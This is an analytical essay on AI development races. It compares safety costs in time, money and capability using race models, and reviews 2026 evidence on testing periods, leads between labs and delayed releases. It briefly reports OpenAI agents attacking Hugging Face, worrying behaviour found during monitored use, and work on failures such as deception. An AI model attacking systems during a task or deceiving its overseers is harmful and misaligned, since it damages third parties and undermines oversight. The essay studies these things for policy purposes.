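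Precautions would have to cost 26 a round, more than six times what all customers pay in total, to raise the short-race threshold to 0.66 through money alone.

In long races, the time cost matters more when the question is which strategy spreads. Always safe spreads only if the probability that carelessness ends in disaster is above a threshold. In the million-step race, doubling s raises that threshold from 0.64 to 0.80, because a faster developer takes more of the market in every round. Doubling c raises it above 1, so always safe would not spread even if carelessness were certain to end in disaster. In the 100-step race, doubling c leaves the threshold at 0.78 and doubling s raises it to 0.89.

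The short-race figures also depend on averaging payoffs over rounds. If developers compare totals instead, all-safe is better in the 100-step race when p is above 0.006. Doubling c raises that threshold to 0.026, but doubling s lowers it to zero, because an unsafe pair then finishes so early that it misses much of the income from customers. When rivals move at the same pace, a delay hurts them only if they value early money more than late money, whereas an expense hurts them either way.

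### Delay and capability

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include time, and safety costs teams only capability. Letting capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1 has the same effect as halving that cost, because full safety then takes up half as much of the range. With two fully hostile teams, this cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero if neither team knows any capabilities, from 67% to 33% if each knows only its own, and from 67% to 42% if each knows both. A low score doesn't make the winner's system less valuable, so the capability cost matters only because it raises a team's chance of losing.

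In a race with a clock, a delay creates a capability gap equal to

length of the delay × rate of progress.

Suppose a careless developer's system scores 40 on some test, gains 3 points a month and cannot exceed 100. One careful developer's system reaches each score three months later. Another careful developer has no delay but adopts a safety measure that permanently takes 9 points off its system's score.

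| Month | Careless developer | Three months late | 9 points weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 61 | 61 |
| 20 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| 23 | 100 | 100 | 91 |

For the first 20 months, customers who look only at the score have no reason to prefer one careful developer to the other. After that, the late developer catches up with its careless rival and ends with the same product, while the other careful developer never catches up.

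The capability lost to a given delay also changes as progress speeds up or slows down. In Qi's release game, where quality is 1 − e^(−t), a delay of half a period lowers quality by 0.24 at t = 1 but by only 0.03 at t = 3.

A developer without rivals would trade capability for time at a different rate. If the safety measure permanently cut the value of its product by 9%, and its discount rate were 10% a year, it would do better to wait up to 11 months for an equally safe method that didn't reduce the product's value. In the table, 9 points are worth three months. The 11 months depend on the discount rate and the three months on a rival's progress, so there is no single exchange rate between time and capability.

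Whether a delay is worse than added expense or lost capability depends on how the race ends. Kokotajlo argued that the date decides a sudden takeoff but hardly matters in a gradual one. He also describes a struggle of almost a decade between powerful factions, which the side with the most capable AI advisers would probably win, even if those advisers were expensive. He applies the same distinction to safety methods. Training AI to have human values seemed to him slow to get right but likely to sacrifice little performance, which suits a gradual transition. Iterated distillation and amplification, which trains an AI to imitate people and then scales it up, seemed quicker to develop but more expensive and less capable, which suits a sudden one. These were quick impressions from 2020, but they show how the better method could depend on the type of race.

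A loss of capability can sometimes be expressed as a cost in money. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures the loss by the extra computing that an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at one task in ten and one at each of the others, the tax is 30% by the same method, though the post gives 40%. This measure works only where extra attempts close the gap.

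Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. He is much less worried about a tax on models that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new system's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11%. Delay would still matter, because alignment research has to keep up with capabilities.

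A safety measure can also have a negative capability cost, meaning that it makes the model more useful. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, to those of an untuned GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. A developer would adopt such a measure without a subsidy or rule, unless it took too long.

### Safety bought with computing

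In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy computing for both performance and safety, and a small lead is less decisive than in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A developer whose performance is 10% below its only rival's still wins 47% of the time.

In the main example, performance grows with the square root of the computing a developer spends on it. Safety grows with the square root of the computing spent on safety, but the model divides that root by performance^θ, where θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. The result is the odds against a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance that the developer causes none.

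Suppose computing gets cheaper and a developer doubles both budgets. Its safety changes by a factor of √2 / (√2)^θ. If θ = 0.5, safety rises from 9 to 10.7 and the chance of avoiding disaster goes from 90% to 91.5%. If θ = 2, safety falls to 6.4 and the chance drops to 86.4%. If θ = 1, safety doesn't change. With other growth rates, safety stays the same when θ equals the exponent for safety divided by the exponent for performance. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, a higher price of computing makes the race safer exactly when θ is above that ratio.

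The same reasoning explains why subsidies can reduce safety. Unless θ is low, a modest discount for one developer makes disaster more likely. A large enough discount makes it less likely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival also often reduces safety. These results are patterns found by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, not proven theorems.

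The case for one very large subsidy assumes that developers value having advanced AI sooner only when they face competition. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the case would not strictly hold otherwise, because a developer with no rivals left would still have a reason to hurry.

### What a refund can buy back

In the round-based race, a government could refund the cost of precautions or help safe developers lose less time. The next table shows the disaster probability above which the always-safe strategy spreads.

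| Remedy | W = 100 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Refund the whole safety cost (c = 0) | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Halve the time lost (s = 1.2) | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Remove the whole delay (s = 1) | 0.02 | 0.50 |

A refund is very effective in the long race but almost useless in the short one. Enough money could still make up for the lost time in the short race, but a government would have to pay each safe developer about 32 a round for safe play to spread at p = 0.5, which is eight times what the whole market pays.

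Slowing careless rivals is another remedy for lost time. In the penalty model of Han and colleagues, it can work even when the developer imposing the penalty loses as much speed as the rival it punishes.

In an article presented in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama argue that tax policy could become a powerful tool for developing safer AI. Tax relief refunds the expense of safety work, but it doesn't make up for the lost time unless the company can use the money to finish sooner. A refund has only a small effect in the short race, which is a reason to doubt that tax relief alone would do much when a race is close.

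Investment in data centres offers a rough parallel. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes from a detailed financial model that the time it takes to get electrical power matters most to a country's competitiveness, with energy costs and tax incentives secondary. The finding concerns data centres, not safety, but it suggests that the AI industry will pay a lot to avoid delay.

### Can computing and AI labour shorten safety work?

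Spending more money shortens a project only if people or machines can do different parts of the work at once. Suppose a safety project takes 12 months, including four months of steps that must follow one another. Twice as many researchers could finish it in eight months and ten times as many in 4.8, but no number could finish it in less than four. A developer with a five-month lead could therefore hire enough researchers to finish the project without losing first place, but one with a three-month lead could not, however much it spent.

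Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that limits on parallel work apply to research in general. Training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work without repeating each other. Better tools for coordinating AI agents would raise the limits, but developing those tools also takes research. Trammell is writing about how fast AI could improve itself, so the same limits would also slow a careless rival. He notes that researchers have barely studied how large these limits are.

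The important factor in a race is how much AI labour speeds up safety work compared with everything else. Suppose a system takes 12 months to build and another six to make safe, and AI labour doubles the speed of some of this work.

| Work that goes twice as fast | Months to build | Months to make safe | Speed ratio s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Both kinds | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Building only | 6 | 6 | 2 |
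| Safety only | 12 | 3 | 1.25 |

If safety work and building both go twice as fast, a six-month safety delay shrinks to three months, but a lead of three months' work also shrinks to six weeks, so the careful developer is no better placed than before. If only building gets faster, safety work takes the same time as before, but it takes longer relative to building.

There is good evidence that AI can speed up some safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents developed training methods that significantly reduced ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. The best of them beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, but each person submitted one idea after at most eight hours of work, while the agents could use a measured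 score to improve theirs. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that AI labour can save time on well-defined problems than that agents are better researchers.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the rest may be harder to speed up. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. Alignment researchers have to judge from indirect evidence whether a system would be safe in situations too dangerous to test, and people often get such judgements wrong. AI agents that learn from human approval may therefore make mistakes that reviewers are especially unlikely to notice. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, AI labour could speed up building more than safety, as in the third row of the table.

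They also warn that AI-generated studies may share errors. Suppose two studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time, but if they share a flaw, both are wrong 10% of the time. A developer that assumed independence would think it had saved months at almost no risk, but it would have exchanged a cost in time for a higher chance of disaster.

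Human time may also remain a bottleneck. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people direct AI research agents that create benchmarks, and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This suggests that, for now, a company cannot get all the time it needs by buying more computing power, though benchmark design is only one kind of research and the result could soon be out of date.

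### When the type of cost decides the conclusion

Time, money and capability are interchangeable when developers can trade them at known rates. A developer without rivals can measure a delay in money as interest, and a weaker product as lost sales. If progress is steady and customers keep comparing products, a delay has the same effect as a capability gap. Developers can also spend money to shorten a delay if extra staff can do safety work in parallel.

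In a close race that the first system past some threshold wins outright, a day's delay can lose a developer the race, while a developer with a weaker system still wins if it passes the threshold first. A modeller who treats the delay as an expense would recommend a subsidy that leaves the race almost unchanged. In a long contest for customers, a modeller who counts only the delay would overlook the expense that leads developers to neglect safety.

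Tan objects that ordinary models of research and development treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay, whereas in a race to AGI it helps determine whether the system is valuable or ruinous. Whether a model treats safety as a cost in time, money or capability, it also has to specify how much the safety work reduces the danger.

A delay and an expense can have different effects even when each falls equally on every firm. In Qi's game with a first-mover share of 0.7, each of two firms expects a payoff of 0.215, and the first system released has a quality of 0.32. A mandatory wait of one period after completion reduces each payoff to 0.195, so both firms still take part and quality stays the same. If each firm instead had to spend 0.25 on a testing laboratory before starting, both would lose money by competing. One could stay out, leaving the other free to wait until quality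 reached 0.91. An expensive safety requirement could therefore end a race that a shared delay would only postpone, although customers would then face a monopoly.

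## How long safety work takes and how large leads are in practice

Users of a race model must choose values for the time that safety takes, the distance between rivals and the reward for first place. Some public evidence exists on each, but very little of it was gathered for this purpose.

### Time for testing

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. By April 2025 it was giving them days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). For some models, it gave them less than a week.

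Dates from outside evaluators support the same conclusion. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days from first access to release |
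| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The table mixes periods of access with periods of work, and it leaves out the companies' own tests, so the total time spent on safety is longer by an unknown amount. Better access may also make up for some of the lost time. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published.)

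Short tests can miss problems that appear only in use. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, according to the think tank IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use.

The US government's plans allow somewhat more time. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public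 may wait longer than 30 days, since a general release usually follows the partners' trial, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. It is hard to tell how long the reviews take in practice. The government finished the details of the scheme in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

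In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed going further in June 2026 by requiring third-party testing and letting the government block a release, but he didn't specify how long the tests should last.

### Releases held back in 2026

Several companies delayed or staged a release in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It later released another model in two forms, according to the model's system card. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards, and it goes only to a few trusted partners. A company loses less time with a staged release like this than with a full delay, because most customers can already pay for most of what the model does.

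OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of an actual delay. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human guidance. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delay to parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations.

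OpenAI also used computing power for safety. It estimates that monitoring its models' activity takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. If a company had no computing power to spare, adding this monitoring would make the same work take 1.2 times as long.

OpenAI's restraint is weak evidence that a company will wait while its rivals continue. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) noted that Anthropic was also staging its releases that summer, although neither company stopped. The Trump administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from either developer, Constantin reported in July in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

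### How to measure a lead in months

Analysts usually estimate a lead by taking the follower's current test score and looking up when the leader first reached it. But companies release models in steps, so the leader may never have had exactly that score. Suppose the best leading model scored 140 on 1 January, its successor scored 150 on 1 July, and a follower reaches 145 on 1 October. The follower is three months behind counting from the successor, nine months counting from the older model, and six months using a straight line between the two. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes these three methods and prefers fitting smooth lines.

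Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap from the release of the first public closed model that matched or beat the open-weight model's score, which tends to give short gaps. The research group Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at cybersecurity.

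| Who trails whom | Gap | Period | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model behind closed models | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model behind closed models | 177 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Open-weight behind closed, general index | 4 months on average | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, length of tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
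| Open-weight behind closed, public tests | 4–6 months | After January 2025 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed, private tests | 8–10 months | After January 2025 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 2026 | Barry |
| Chinese behind US models | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |

The wider gap on private tests suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them to public questions, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. The choice of method affects the estimate about as much as the choice of test. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

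The leading open-weight model in Raschka's analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so by his method China was at most about three months behind in December. That is well below the seven-month average since 2023, though the two figures come from different indexes. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the scores of the best US and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026), but that gap could mean weeks or many months, depending on how fast scores are rising.

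The gaps between the leading American companies are smaller still. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models that score 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 in Epoch AI's data. At 14 points a year, that spread is about five weeks of progress. In April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a gap of nearly three months. These differences are well within the margin of error, since the uncertainty range for a single model spans about 10 points. The scores show only that the leaders were probably within a few months of one another.

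### What unreleased models hide

All these estimates use models that outsiders can test. A company's real lead is

public lead + time the leader holds models back − time the follower does.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company published the model's system card on 7 April, according to *Overview*, a guide to the card. For those six weeks, the model existed but no public ranking could include it. If a rival released its own models after two weeks, Anthropic's real lead at that point would have been four weeks longer than its public lead.

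Safeguards also distort the figures. Mozilla notes that the index it cites scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with some requests routed to other models. The same model without safeguards could score higher on the blocked tasks, and the developer can use that version itself.

Holding models back for safety makes a leader look closer to its rivals than it is. A policymaker who relied on public scores could conclude that a country had no time to spare for safety, even though its public lead was small partly because its companies had already taken that time. If the follower is more secretive than the leader, as a Chinese company or a government project might be, public scores can instead make the lead look larger than it is.

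### What first place has been worth

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023. By early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index of public models, but a lead in test scores doesn't show how customers divide their spending. In Qi's main example, the first firm keeps 70% of the market whatever happens later. If these two companies shared the market, OpenAI would have to earn about 2.3 times as much as Anthropic to match that example.

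Google's record is more mixed. It invented much of the underlying technology but was slow to turn it into a product. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that Google then caught up, perhaps took the lead, and had fallen behind again by August 2026. By then, the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were content to let others lead. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit whichever wins, and they lose less by coming second than a developer with no such stake would.

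Late entrants can therefore catch up in capability, at least in this market. It is hard to tell how often they do, because companies that entered late and failed attract less attention than Anthropic. Google and Amazon could also afford years of losses that would have put a smaller company out of business.

A permanent share may be the wrong way to describe the reward. On the newsletter Interconnects' account, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open-weight models make a task much cheaper once they can do it. The leader then has each task to itself for a while. If it earns everything until a follower matches it and half of the profits afterwards, its first-mover share is

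m = 1/2 + lead / (2 × product's useful life).

| Lead | Useful life 10 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 months | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 7 months | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

With a four-month lead, a share of 0.7 is reasonable for a model that becomes obsolete in ten months but too high for a product line that lasts for years, unless customers find it hard to switch. Price competition raises the leader's share because it makes the period after the follower arrives less profitable for both. If it halved their combined profits in that period, the leader's share from a four-month lead over two years would be 0.64 rather than 0.58. In Qi's model, even a share of 0.55 brings the first release forward by more than half, so a lower share would weaken but not remove the pressure to release early.

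### Is unsafe development really 50% faster?

If safety work only adds time at the end, the speed ratio s is one plus the ratio of the added time to the time a careless developer would need. The next table uses 30-day months.

| Time added by safety | Careless developer needs 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, as in several outside tests | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 30 days, the executive order's maximum | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
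| 90 days, as in the rejected draft | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Six months, as reported for GPT-4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The usual s = 1.5 fits GPT-4 if the rest of its development took a year. It is much too high for the one-week outside tests of 2025 and 2026, unless companies' own safety work takes far longer. A 30-day review would bring s back to 1.5 for a company that needs only two months per model. That pace is plausible, since OpenAI released Astra 69 days after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A review that delayed every rival equally would matter less.

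The table probably overstates the effect of testing over a whole race, because companies build the next model while they test the last one. A month of testing then delays every release by a month but doesn't lengthen the time between releases. Work that interrupts training is closer to what s measures. If OpenAI's two-week pause delayed everything else by two weeks, s was about 1.12 over the 133 days between the releases of GPT-5.5 and Astra.

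Nobody has measured s directly. Measuring it would require knowing how fast a company would progress if it dropped all its safety work, including the alignment training that also makes its products more useful. For some of that work, s could be below 1, because a model that ignores instructions may need more fixing before anyone will pay for it.

Han and colleagues' winner-takes-all rule has fit the market very badly so far. Companies that came second have kept large businesses, and the lead has passed from one company to another. The rule might still describe a race to an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up. Revenue from chatbots and coding tools can't show whether such a race is coming. If it is, leads of a few weeks between the top companies would leave each of them very little time for safety work unless the others slowed down too.

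The cost of a short delay may be the easiest of the missing numbers to find. OpenAI could compare how many customers it lost to rivals during Astra's weeks of delay with how many returned after the release. If most came back, a month's delay for safety would cost a company little more than that month's extra revenue, and models in which a lost lead is permanent would greatly overestimate the cost of safety.
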